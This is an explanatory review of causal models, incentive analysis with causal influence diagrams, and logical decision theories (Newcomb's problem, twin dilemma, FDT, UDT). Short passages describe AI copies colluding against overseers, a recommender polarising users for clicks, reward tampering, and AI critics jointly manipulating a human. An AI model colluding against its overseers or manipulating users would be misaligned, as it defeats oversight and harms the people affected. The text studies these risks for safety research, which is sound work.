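# Causal models and logical decision theory in AI safety: how they differ and why their researchers rarely meet

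## Causal models, decision theories and the puzzles that divide them

Causal modelling and logical decision theory are two ways of reasoning about what would happen if an agent acted differently. Causal modelling originated in statistics, econometrics and computer science. Some AI safety researchers now use it to identify which parts of the world an AI system has an incentive to influence. Logical decision theory comes from a philosophical dispute over rational choice that Robert Nozick started in 1969 with a puzzle about two boxes. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, among others, developed it for agents that other agents can predict or copy.

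Both approaches start from a graph of what depends on what, change one item in it, and work out the consequences. They disagree over which item to change and what else should change with it. The disagreement makes no difference in everyday decisions, so most of the argument is about a handful of stylised puzzles.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, that gives each variable's value as a function of its direct causes and random factors. Each equation has the form V = f(parents of V, ε), where the parents are the direct causes and ε stands for everything else that affects V. The causes on the right determine the effect on the left, so the equations cannot be rearranged like those in ordinary algebra.

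Hammond, Everitt, Richens and colleagues, in *Causality: A Brief Introduction*, use a garden as their example. It has three variables:

- Rain = yes, with probability 30%
- Sprinkler = on if Rain = no, otherwise off
- Grass = green if Rain = yes or Sprinkler = on, otherwise not green

Suppose a neighbour sees that the sprinkler is off. In this garden the sprinkler is off only when it rains, so the neighbour can be certain that the grass will turn green. This inference is conditioning, which means keeping the cases that fit the observation and discarding the rest.

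Now suppose the neighbour climbs the fence and switches the sprinkler off regardless of the weather. The grass will turn green only if it rains, which has a 30% chance. Switching the sprinkler off in this way is an intervention. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose work most of the field follows, writes it as do(Sprinkler = off). To compute its effect, we replace the sprinkler's equation with "Sprinkler = off" and leave the other equations alone. This removes the arrow from Rain to Sprinkler, so the state of the sprinkler no longer carries any information about the rain. A randomised drug trial intervenes in the same way. A coin flip determines who takes the drug, so education and health insurance no longer affect who takes it.

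Questions about what would have happened are harder. Suppose the sprinkler was on and the grass turned green. Would it have turned green if the sprinkler had been off? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) answers this in three steps. The first is to update on what happened: the sprinkler was on, so there was no rain. The second is to replace the sprinkler's equation with "off", and the third is to recompute the state of the grass with the weather unchanged. With neither rain nor sprinkler, the grass would not have turned green. Updating has to come before intervening here because the observation concerns the actual day, when nobody intervened on the sprinkler.

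| Pearl's level | Question about the garden | Expression | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | How likely is green grass if someone sees the sprinkler off? | P(green \| Sprinkler = off) | 100% |
| Intervention | How likely is green grass if someone switches the sprinkler off? | P(green \| do(Sprinkler = off)) | 30% |
| Counterfactual | The sprinkler was on and the grass is green. How likely is it that the grass would have been green with the sprinkler off? | P(green with Sprinkler off \| Sprinkler = on, green) | 0% |

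Each level requires more knowledge than the one above it in the table. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) explains that a joint probability distribution over the variables is enough for association. Interventions also require a graph whose arrows represent causal effects, and counterfactuals require the underlying deterministic equations.

The difference between interventions and counterfactuals is easy to underestimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates it with Ted, who worked with asbestos and developed lung cancer, in a population where 11% of exposed people and 6% of unexposed people develop the disease. A regulator can use those figures to work out what a ban would achieve, but they don't settle whether Ted would have stayed healthy without the asbestos. They are consistent with more than one answer. If 6 of every 11 exposed patients would have fallen ill anyway, the probability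 that Ted would have stayed healthy is about 45%. If asbestos harms some people and protects others, the probability could be as high as 100%.

In their garden example, Hammond and colleagues write that making the grass green tomorrow has no effect on the sprinkler today, as long as no one predicts the intervention. That condition is safe to assume for a lawn, but much of what follows concerns agents whose actions are predicted.

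### The smoking lesion

Decision theory is about which act D an agent should choose, given its beliefs and a utility function U that scores outcomes. Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that the agent should maximise expected utility, the average of U weighted by probability, but they disagree about which probabilities to use. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) gives the two standard answers in Pearl's notation. Evidential decision theory (EDT) picks the act d with the highest E[U | D = d], the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Causal decision theory (CDT) picks the act with the highest E[U | do(D = d)], the act whose effects are best. Both also take into account what the agent has already observed.

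If an act is correlated with the outcome only because it causes the outcome, the two formulas give the same number. They come apart when something else causes both the act and the outcome. Statisticians call this confounding, and the standard illustration in decision theory is the smoking lesion, a problem from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. In an imaginary world smoking does not cause cancer. An arterial lesion does, and the lesion also makes people love smoking. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use, 99% of people with the lesion develop a fatal cancer, against 1% of people without it. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000, with dollars standing in for utility. The agent cannot tell whether it has the lesion. As a structural causal model:

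- Lesion = f(random factors)
- D (smoke or refrain) = f(Lesion, random factors)
- Cancer = f(Lesion, random factors)
- U = $1,000 if the agent smokes, plus $1,000,000 if it escapes cancer

Take the extreme case in which everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. Conditioning on smoking then means conditioning on having the lesion, so

E[U | D = smoke] = 1% × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

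E[U | D = refrain] = 99% × $1,000,000 = $990,000

and an EDT agent refrains. An intervention cuts the arrow from Lesion to D, which leaves the chance of cancer where it was before the agent began to deliberate. If half the population has the lesion, that chance is 50%, and

E[U | do(D = smoke)] = 50% × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $501,000

E[U | do(D = refrain)] = 50% × $1,000,000 = $500,000

so a CDT agent smokes. The 50% is only for illustration. Whatever the frequency of the lesion, smoking comes out $1,000 ahead.

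EDT and CDT can disagree even when the correlation is imperfect. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example in which a potassium deficiency makes Cheryl likely to eat a banana and likely to have a migraine. She has the deficiency on 20% of days. On those days each effect has a 90% chance, and on other days 10%. A banana is worth 1 unit to her and a migraine −20. The chance of a migraine is about 65% given that she eats a banana and about 12% given that she abstains. If an intervention sets whether she eats it, the chance is 26% either way. EDT therefore favors abstaining, which it scores at about −2.4 against −12 for eating, while CDT favors eating, at −4.2 against −5.2 for abstaining.

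The smoking lesion is weaker evidence that EDT gives bad advice than many people think. If Cheryl knows that her deliberation has cut the arrow from the deficiency to her breakfast, her beliefs should no longer include the correlation, and the two formulas agree again. Yudkowsky and Soares, who reject EDT on other grounds, call the smoking lesion "badly confused". In a population of EDT agents nobody would smoke, so the correlation that deters them would not exist. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, reaches much the same point from the equations: if the lesion does not affect how people reason or what they believe, it can affect whether they smoke only if some of them follow neither EDT nor CDT. The example still shows what confounding is, but it leaves unclear how a reasoning agent could end up confounded in this way.

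Sjölander, a biostatistician, also wrote in 2026 that the potential of such equations in decision theory appears to be unexplored. That goes too far, since the Stanford Encyclopedia traces the idea of treating an agent's act as an intervention to Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour in 1994. But his remark suggests that researchers in causal modelling and decision theory still have little contact.

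### Newcomb's problem

Nozick's puzzle replaces the lesion with a predictor. An agent may take two boxes, A and B, or only box B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, while box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already set up the boxes and gone away. She put the million in box B if she predicted that the agent would take only box B, and otherwise left it empty.

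| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An EDT agent conditions on its act. If it takes one box, the predictor has probably foreseen this, and box B is full with probability 99%. If it takes two, box B is full with probability 1%:

E[U | D = one box] = 99% × $1,000,000 = $990,000

E[U | D = two boxes] = 1% × $1,001,000 + 99% × $1,000 = $11,000

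So it takes one box, and with these sums of money it would do so whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

A CDT agent intervenes on its act. The prediction lies in the past and the act cannot cause it, so box B has some fixed probability p of being full:

E[U | do(D = one box)] = p × $1,000,000

E[U | do(D = two boxes)] = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one, whatever p is. A CDT agent that understands itself will expect the predictor to have foreseen its choice, and will put p at about 1%. It then compares an expected $10,000 from one box with $11,000 from both, and takes both, knowing that it will most likely leave with $1,000.

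The obvious objection to CDT is that its followers end up poor. Its defenders answer that the predictor has set out to reward irrationality, and that being rich doesn't prove someone chose well from the options they had. *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), a critical reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that even when both boxes are transparent, taking both is rational, although almost everyone who takes only one gets a million. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that one can invent a problem to reward any foolish rule, such as picking whichever option comes first in the alphabet, but they deny that Newcomb's problem is of this kind. They argue that the predictor pays for a predicted act, whatever reasoning led to it, so anyone can collect the million by predictably taking one box.

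The dispute is partly about what counts as doing well. Sjölander tries to define this by imagining a policy-maker who could make a whole population follow one decision theory, and asking which theory would earn people more on average. Under some assumptions about the accuracy of the agents' beliefs and of the predictor, CDT beats EDT only if switching the population from EDT to CDT raises the chance of a two-box prediction by less than the ratio of the small prize to the large one, which here is one in a thousand. A predictor who judges people by age and education might not react to the switch, in which case CDT earns more. If she can detect how people reason, EDT earns more. Philosophers usually don't specify which sort of predictor she is, and the debate is probably more heated because people picture different ones.

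Gibbard and Harper noticed in 1978 that Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion have the same formal structure. Renaming the prediction "cancer" and two-boxing "smoking" leaves the probabilities and the causal graph unchanged, which is why $990,000 and $11,000 appeared in both calculations. An agent that uses either formula has to treat the two cases alike. An EDT agent takes one box and doesn't smoke, while a CDT agent takes both boxes and smokes. Yet many people feel that the agent who does best takes one box *and* smokes.

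Yudkowsky argues that the feeling reflects a real difference between the two problems, one that even CDT recognizes. A CDT agent offered a binding contract to take one box will sign it before the predictor makes her prediction, because signing causes her to put the million in the box. The same agent will refuse a contract never to smoke, even before the cancer has spread, because signing does nothing for its health. The difference is that the predictor uses a model of the agent's reasoning and the lesion doesn't.

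Functional decision theory (FDT) builds on that difference. An FDT agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision algorithm wherever anyone runs or predicts that algorithm. It takes one box because a good predictor would have made a different prediction if the algorithm's output had been different. It also smokes, since the lesion would have been there regardless.

An agent using updateless decision theory (UDT) follows the policy that looks best by the beliefs the agent held before observing anything, where a policy is a full mapping from observations to acts. The entry *Updateless Decision Theory* on LessWrong, the forum where much of this work appeared, credits the theory to Wei Dai, who first described it in the post *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009).

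### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Newcomb's predictor can look like a contrivance. The twin prisoner's dilemma does without her. An agent and its psychological twin sit in separate rooms, unable to communicate, and each must cooperate or defect. Both know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations. With the payoffs that Yudkowsky and Soares use:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
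|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | Agent $1,000,000, twin $1,000,000 | Agent $0, twin $1,001,000 |
| Agent defects | Agent $1,001,000, twin $0 | Agent $1,000, twin $1,000 |

The agent's payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, as David Lewis pointed out in 1979. The twin's cooperation corresponds to the full box, and defecting adds $1,000 whatever the twin does. A CDT agent reasons that its choice can't affect its twin's, so it defects. The twin does the same, and each gets $1,000. An EDT agent treats its choice as evidence of the twin's. If the two choices are certain to match, it compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and cooperates. An FDT agent also cooperates, because it reasons that both choices come from the same reasoning and will therefore be the same.

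Salamon (2009), in the LessWrong post *Decision theory*, uses a case of this kind to show how much Pearl's method leaves open. The method specifies what happens once someone sets a variable, but not which variable an agent should imagine setting when it considers its options. If the variable is the physical act, the agent behaves like a CDT agent. If it is the circuitry between the agent's senses and its movements, the agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor scanned that circuitry before filling the boxes. But the agent still defects against an opponent who never scanned it, because changing its own circuitry does not change the opponent's. To cooperate there, the agent has to imagine setting the output of an abstract computation that both players carry out, and it is debatable whether an arrow from such a computation to two physical bodies belongs in a causal graph.

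People rarely meet exact copies of themselves, but MacDermott and colleagues point out that anyone who has an AI system's source code or model weights can duplicate it, and that other agents may be able to inspect it. They also see a danger in cooperation between copies. Some safety proposals have AI systems police one another and rely on them to defect, but systems that reason their way to cooperating in the twin's dilemma might also conclude that they should collude against their overseers.

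### A designer's question and an agent's question

The same garden and the same boxes can be used to study two different questions. Hammond and colleagues look at the gardener, Mr Jones, from outside. They mark the sprinkler as his decision and the green grass as his utility, which turns the causal graph into a causal influence diagram. From this they work out that he will run the sprinkler whenever it does not rain. A designer can study an AI system in the same way before anyone deploys it, asking what the system will be driven to influence once trained.

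Dai begins the post by asking the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, with access to its own source code and to a string of bits that holds all its memories and sensory data. The algorithm has to choose an output, but it cannot just look up what its source code will produce, because producing that output is its task.

How an agent should choose is a question for designers as well as philosophers, because the way a system evaluates its options affects what it has an incentive to influence. The incentive analyses that MacDermott and colleagues build on assumed agents that follow CDT, and an agent that follows a different theory would have different incentives.

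## How causal diagrams identify an AI system's incentives

The Causal Incentives Working Group, most of whose members are at Google DeepMind, Oxford and Imperial College London, has worked on the designer's question since 2019. Its main tool is the influence diagram, which decision analysts have used since the 1980s to help people make better decisions. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) instead draw an influence diagram of a machine-learning system and its surroundings, and use it to work out how the system will behave if training succeeds in maximising its objective.

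One of their examples is a content recommender, which chooses posts for a user and earns utility from clicks. Its designers want it to choose posts that suit the user's interests, but not to use polarising posts to make the user click more predictably.

### The recommender as a diagram

A causal influence diagram has three kinds of node. Chance nodes are ordinary variables, a decision node stands for the agent's act D, and a utility node stands for the quantity U that the agent maximises. An arrow from a variable into the decision node is an information link, meaning the agent observes that variable before it acts. Every other arrow represents a direct causal effect, as in the garden example.

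The recommender's diagram has five nodes. The arrows below follow Everitt and colleagues, while the numbers are only for illustration:

- Original opinion = left or right, with probability 50% each, and mildly held
- Model = Original opinion (this is the platform's model of the user, here a perfect one)
- Feed = the act D, which combines a slant (left or right) with a tone (calm or angry), and which the recommender chooses after observing Model
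- New opinion = same side as Original opinion, still mild after a calm feed but strong after an angry one
- Clicks = the utility U, which is the click rate in the table, halved if the feed has the wrong slant for the user

| | New opinion is mild | New opinion is strong |
|---|---|---|
| Calm feed | 20% | 50% |
| Angry feed | 10% | 40% |

Feed has no equation because it is the decision, and this kind of model specifies a function for every variable except the decision. The agent completes the model by choosing a decision rule R, also called a policy. Adding R produces an ordinary structural causal model, in which interventions and counterfactuals work in the usual way. An optimal rule maximizes expected utility.

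In this example, a calm feed on the user's own side leaves the user's opinions mild and yields 20%. An angry one makes them strong and yields 40%. The optimal rule is therefore to infer the user's side from Model and serve an angry feed with that slant. Angry posts are less attractive in themselves, and the recommender gains from them only because they strengthen the user's opinions.

### Four kinds of incentive

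A variable has *value of information* if observing it before acting would raise the agent's maximum expected utility. Without Model, the recommender would have to guess the user's side. Its angry feed would have the right slant half the time, for an average of (40% + 20%) / 2 = 30%, so observing Model raises the average by 10 percentage points. Observing a randomly assigned account number would not raise it.

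A variable has a *response incentive* if every optimal decision rule makes the act respond to it. If an intervention on Original opinion turned a left-wing user into a right-wing one, Model would change, and so would the feed. Designers want a system to respond to a shutdown command, but in some other cases they don't want a response. Everitt and colleagues also discuss a university's grade predictor that sees which high school an applicant attended. Race affects which school people attend, and the school affects their grades. Race has no value of information because the predictor already sees the school, but it has a response incentive because changing an applicant's race would change the school and therefore the prediction. Removing the school from the predictor's inputs removes that incentive.

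A variable has *value of control* if the agent would gain from choosing how that variable behaves as well as choosing its own action. A recommender that could set New opinion directly would make it strong and then show a calm feed, getting 50% instead of 40%. A variable can have value of control even if the agent can't affect it. In a blog post for the working group, Everitt, Fox and colleagues point out that Mr Jones would value control over the weather, although his sprinkler has no effect on it.

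An *instrumental control incentive* requires the ability as well. The agent has one on a variable X if, for every optimal rule and some alternative act d,

E[U with X as it would be under d | observations] ≠ E[U | observations]

The right-hand side is the ordinary expected utility of the optimal rule. The left-hand side is the expected utility when the agent still follows that rule but X takes the value it would have had if the agent had done d. If X is New opinion and d is a calm feed, the recommender still shows its angry feed, but to a user whose opinions have stayed mild. The click rate falls from 40% to 10%, so the two sides differ and the recommender has the incentive.

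This is a counterfactual inside a counterfactual. The blog post makes it easier to picture by giving the agent two copies of its act, one that affects the world only through X and one that affects it in every other way. The agent has a control incentive on X if the first copy makes a difference to utility. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner ask a related question, which is whether the agent would act differently if it had no influence on X. Here the recommender would switch to a calm feed, because if opinions stayed mild whatever the feed, a calm feed would earn 20% and an angry one 10%.

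### Reading incentives off the arrows

Computing these quantities requires a full set of equations, which designers rarely have. The main results of *Agent Incentives* show how much designers can determine from the arrows alone.

| Incentive on X | The graph allows it if | Where it can arise in the recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | after adding a link X → D, X still carries information about U, given D and the agent's other observations | Original opinion, Model |
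| Response incentive | a directed path leads from X to D, once useless information links are gone | Original opinion, Model |
| Value of control | a directed path leads from X to U, once useless information links are gone | Original opinion, Model, New opinion, Clicks |
| Instrumental control incentive | a directed path leads from D to U through X, or ends at X if X is itself the utility | New opinion, Clicks |

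A directed path follows the arrows forward. Information can also travel backward, since wet ground is evidence of rain, so the criterion for value of information uses a broader notion called d-separation. Information passes along a chain of causes, or between two effects of a common cause, unless the variable in the middle is already known. It passes between two causes of a common effect only if that effect, or something downstream of it, is known. Model meets the criterion because of the path Model ← Original opinion → New opinion → Clicks. The account number does not, so its link to the decision is useless in the table's sense. The criterion applies only to variables that are not downstream of the decision, because adding a link from a downstream variable back to the decision would create a loop.

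Everitt and colleagues prove that all four criteria are sound and complete. Soundness means that if a graph fails a criterion, no model with that graph has the corresponding incentive, whatever its equations. Completeness means that if a graph meets the criterion, at least one model with that graph has the incentive. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, explains that completeness is useful in practice because a complete criterion rules out an incentive whenever the graph alone is enough to do so.

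The proof of soundness for control incentives is short. If no path leads from D to X, the agent's decision cannot change X, and if no path leads from X to U, changing X does not affect U. In both cases the two sides of the inequality above are equal. To prove completeness, Everitt and colleagues show that for any graph with a path from D through X to U, one can construct equations that make the two sides differ.

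So a missing path rules out the incentive, but a path shows only that the incentive is possible. Original opinion meets the criterion for value of control, yet with the numbers above the recommender would gain nothing by controlling it, because Model already reflects it perfectly. The criteria also don't measure how strong an incentive is. They give the same result for a recommender that would gain one click in a million by changing opinions as for one that would double its clicks.

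### Changing the objective

The control incentive on New opinion comes from the path Feed → New opinion → Clicks. The direct arrow Feed → Clicks is harmless, since it represents clicks that the recommender gets by choosing posts the user likes. Everitt and colleagues keep the direct arrow and remove the path through New opinion by changing the utility to *predicted* clicks, which the platform calculates from the feed and a separately trained model of the user's preferences. New opinion then has no path to the utility, so the criterion rules out a control incentive on it. In the example, a good predictor would estimate click rates of 20% for a calm feed and 10% for an angry one, the rates for a user whose opinions are still mild, so the recommender would show calm feeds.

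The new objective removes a motive for changing opinions, but a feed can still change its readers' opinions as a side effect. Carey separately defines the impact incentive, which covers both side effects and influence as a means to utility. Other remedies for manipulation try to limit the change itself.

The fix also depends on how the platform trains its click predictor. In ordinary logs, an angry feed has already made users' opinions strong by the time they click, so a predictor trained on those logs predicts 40% for angry feeds and 20% for calm ones. The recommender then polarises its users exactly as before, although the diagram contains no path from New opinion to the utility. Everitt and colleagues warned that the predictor must estimate what the *original* user would click on, and suggested training it on how many clicks each post would get if the platform offered it individually.

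### How to tell where the agent is

The same diagram describes the platform whether its predictor is good or bad. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, conclude that this casts doubt on whether incentives can be reliably read off graphs. Everitt is an author of both papers, so the criticism comes from inside the programme. *Discovering Agents* proposes using experiments to find out which parts of a system are agents and what their goals are, instead of assuming that the modeller already knows.

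"Discovering Agents" defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if it found that its actions had different effects. A rock the right size to block a pipe is good at stopping water, but it is not an agent, because it would not change if someone widened the pipe. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

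To turn the definition into a test, Kenton and colleagues give each variable a second variable for its mechanism, meaning the way it depends on its direct causes. The mechanism of a decision is the decision rule R. The test then has four steps:

1. Change one mechanism at a time while holding the others fixed. Draw an arrow from it to any mechanism that responds.
2. For each arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V, cut W off from everything it affects. If V's mechanism still responds, W matters for its own sake and not as a means to something else.
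3. Cut V off from everything it affects. If V's mechanism now stops responding, it was responding because of V's consequences.
4. If an arrow passes both checks, mark V as a decision and W as a utility. Decisions and utilities that such arrows connect belong to the same agent.

In their example, a mouse on the middle of three squares chooses to go left or right, and on the icy floor it ends up where it intended 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 90%. Going right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%, and going left with probability 30%, so the mouse goes right. It will go left instead if an experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left and it has had time to learn this, or if the floor becomes so slippery that it usually slides the wrong way. But if its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, it stops adapting to the ice. The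 test therefore identifies the cheese as the mouse's utility and its position as only a means.

Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on whether we include the process that created it. An installed thermostat will not adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, so it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together form an agent. Kenton and colleagues likewise say that in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, the training process is an agent but the frozen policy it produces generally is not.

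The test distinguishes the two recommender platforms. Suppose angry feeds stopped making opinions strong. On the platform that trains on logs, the retrained predictor would lower its estimate for angry feeds from 40% to 10%, and the recommender would switch to calm ones. Its decision rule responds to how people form opinions, a sign that it influences those opinions in a goal-directed way. On the other platform, nothing would change. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the graphical criteria are trustworthy only when no mechanism except the agent's decision rule responds to other mechanisms.

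Their test also resolves an objection that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raised in 2019. In one common reinforcement learning design, an actor chooses actions based on the output of a critic, which learns to predict rewards. A modeller who treats only the critic as an agent will find no control incentive on the state of the world or the reward, although the system as a whole does try to influence both. Under the test, the actor and critic count as two agents with different utilities, so the criteria for a single agent don't apply. A modeller who leaves out the internal details and treats the actor and critic as one agent will find the expected incentives.

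Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions. The most demanding are probably that experimenters can impose any mechanism they like, and that agents learn of each change and respond optimally. These are easier to satisfy in a software simulation than in a deployed product with human users. The procedure can also fail when two agents share a utility, as when it treats a person and a robot that assists them as a single agent.

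### Whether capable agents must learn causal models

An incentive analysis starts from a causal graph, which someone has to supply. Everitt and colleagues list this as one of the method's limitations, but add that many of the arrows follow from the designers' own choices. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, suggest the agent itself as another possible source of the graph.

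"Robust agents learn causal world models" considers an agent that performs well after many kinds of change to its environment. Each change is an intervention on one or more variables, and the agent knows which change has occurred. Its regret δ is the gap between its expected utility and the best possible. The paper proves that if δ is zero for all such changes and mixtures of them, then in almost every environment the agent's behaviour determines the full causal graph and the probabilities of everything upstream of the utility. If δ is small, the behaviour determines an approximate model, with errors that grow in proportion to δ.

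The proof relies on the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose that change A occurs with probability q and change B otherwise, and vary q until the agent's best decision switches. At that point its two options are equally good, so

q × Δ(A) + (1 − q) × Δ(B) = 0

where Δ is the difference in expected utility between the options after each change. By finding enough of these switching points, one can work out the causal relations, including those between variables that the agent never observes. Richens and Everitt compare the agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received an unfamiliar treatment. To make good decisions there without a period of trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms.

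The theorem requires the agent to cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, which is a strong condition. It also covers only tasks in which the agent's decision does not affect the environment, such as classifying images or predicting grades. It therefore excludes the recommender, whose feed changes the opinions that lead users to click. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases, since the restriction mainly simplifies the proof.

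Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, do cover agents that change their environment, but they ask for competence at many goals instead of in many environments. Their agent pursues goals made of up to n sub-goals, and its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. They give it a choice between two incompatible goals and infer from its choice which one is more likely to succeed. From such choices they reconstruct the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

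√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P = 50% and the agent is optimal on goals with up to 101 sub-goals, the error is at most about 7 percentage points, and this bound shrinks as the goals get longer. An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action does not need to have learned such a model, and Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could extract one from its behaviour.

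They tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The reconstructed probabilities were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

A model of this kind contains less causal knowledge than the one in the 2024 theorem. It predicts the next state from the present state and the action, but it need not show which of two variables in the same state causes the other. If the platform records opinions and clicks together at each time step, such a model could predict both without determining whether the diagram should have an arrow from opinions to clicks. The control criterion depends on that arrow. The theorem also shows only that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it.

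Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, relaxes the assumptions further. The agent may act at random some of the time and needs to do well only on average over a set of test goals. If it sees only part of its environment, it must carry something like a memory of what it has seen. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses the same extension. Nayebi also finds that when the agent sees the whole state, we can infer from its competence what would happen under each intervention, but generally not counterfactuals about what another action would have led to on the same occasion, just as we could not settle Ted's case from the figures on asbestos.

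If capable systems learn causal models, they might also be able to reason about incentives. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) describes language-model agents that draw a causal influence diagram of their task, consult it before acting and revise it as they go. Members of the working group have also begun to measure goal-directedness, in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025). *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) recounts how others have used the diagrams to define deception and to model reward tampering, in which a system alters its own reward function. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls the original analysis descriptive because that analysis identifies the incentives an existing system has. The paper proposes installing incentives in a running agent and measuring whether they change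 what the agent does.

### The decision theory behind the diagrams

All these analyses judge a decision rule by the causal effects of the acts it produces. Richens and Everitt write the expected utility of a rule as E[U | do(D = R(observations))], and the control criterion counts only paths that start at D. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), an early paper from the same programme, supports such a restriction on the grounds that incentives should predict behaviour, so an agent can have an incentive to control only what it can influence within the model. An agent that evaluates its options by their causal effects follows causal decision theory.

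In the causal diagram of Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the prediction and the act to the payoff, but none runs from the act to the prediction. The control criterion therefore rules out any incentive to influence the prediction. This is correct for a CDT agent but not for an FDT agent, which treats the prediction as depending on its algorithm's output.

Kenton and colleagues meet a similar difficulty in a game where one agent's act doesn't affect its own utility but its decision rule does, because a second agent adapts to that rule. Their assumptions exclude agents that exploit this effect, and they leave open which systems would learn to do so. In the tutorial slides *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023) consider an AI helper that criticises another AI system on behalf of a human. They ask whether such systems optimise their acts or their decision rules,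 and they list joint manipulation of the human as one possible outcome. In an influence diagram, the decision node has no probability distribution until the agent chooses a rule. MacDermott and colleagues give the node a distribution from the start. On their account, CDT and EDT disagree about how the agent should use that distribution to calculate expected utility.

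## How logical decision theory asks what would follow if an algorithm chose otherwise

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed handling Newcomb's problem by keeping Pearl's diagrams and adding a node for the output of the calculation the agent is carrying out. Arrows lead from this node to both the act and the prediction, and the agent imagines intervening on that node instead of on the act. He called this timeless decision theory (TDT), and FDT grew out of it.

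### Two calculators

In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2009) argued that causal graphs need the extra node even when nobody is making a decision. His example is a pair of calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to compute 123 × 456. Suppose an engineer inspected both completely before launch but has not done the multiplication herself. Because she knows their common causes, d-separation implies that she should learn nothing more about one display from seeing the other. Yet if she hears that the calculator on Mars shows 56,088, she will conclude that the one on Venus does too.

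She already knows every physical common cause, so the remaining link between the calculators must be the answer to the multiplication. A graph that satisfies the rules therefore needs a node for that answer, with an arrow to each calculator. The node behaves like an ordinary cause even when the calculators are unreliable. If two calculators show 56,088 and a third shows 56,086, we treat all three as evidence about a single answer and conclude that the third is probably wrong.

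Yudkowsky's follow-up post, *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009), applies the argument to an agent that knows its own source code and knows that a predictor has a copy. The agent doesn't yet know what it will decide or what the predictor foresaw, but it expects the two to match. The only unknown that both can depend on is the output of the agent's decision calculation. A TDT agent cuts the node for that output off from whatever led to it, sets it to each option in turn and recomputes everything downstream, including what the predictor did in the past. The cut also stops the agent from inferring that an option must be best merely because it is supposing that it chooses that option.

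In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) described the theory as an extension of causal decision networks. He acknowledged from the start that it was incomplete. In particular, he had no general way to draw the arrows when one computation reasons about another without running it, or when two computations are only loosely correlated.

### A theory without arrows

Wei Dai posted *Towards a New Decision Theory* on 13 August 2009, less than a week before Yudkowsky's outline, because he saw little hope that Yudkowsky would publish TDT soon. The post did not yet use the name UDT, as the *Timeline of decision theory* points out, and it contains no causal graph. Dai treats the world as a computer program that calls the agent's algorithm, S, as a subroutine. The twin prisoner's dilemma would be a very short program:

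- Agent's move = S(situation)
- Twin's move = S(situation)
- Payoff = the entry in the payoff table for these two moves

To evaluate an output, the agent works out how the program would run if S returned that output. If S returns "cooperate", both moves become "cooperate". If the twin instead ran a different program, S′, that always gives the same output as S, its move would also change, because of the mathematical relation between the two programs.

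Working out such relations can be arbitrarily hard, so Dai simply assumes that the agent has a "mathematical intuition" subroutine that supplies probabilities. The agent returns the output Y with the highest value of

Σ P_Y(E) × U(E)

where E ranges over the ways the program could run, and P_Y(E) is the probability that the subroutine gives to E on the supposition that S returns Y.

In the discussion that followed, Dai called this an evidential version of TDT and asked what advantage the causal version had over just adding "S returns Y" as a provisional axiom and seeing what follows. One reply was that a graph also shows which way a dependence runs. In an example of Gary Drescher's, a pedestrian crosses the road only when it is clear. She should not suppose that she crosses now and conclude from this that no car is coming. A graph with an arrow from the traffic to her decision blocks that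 inference, which the provisional axiom alone may allow.

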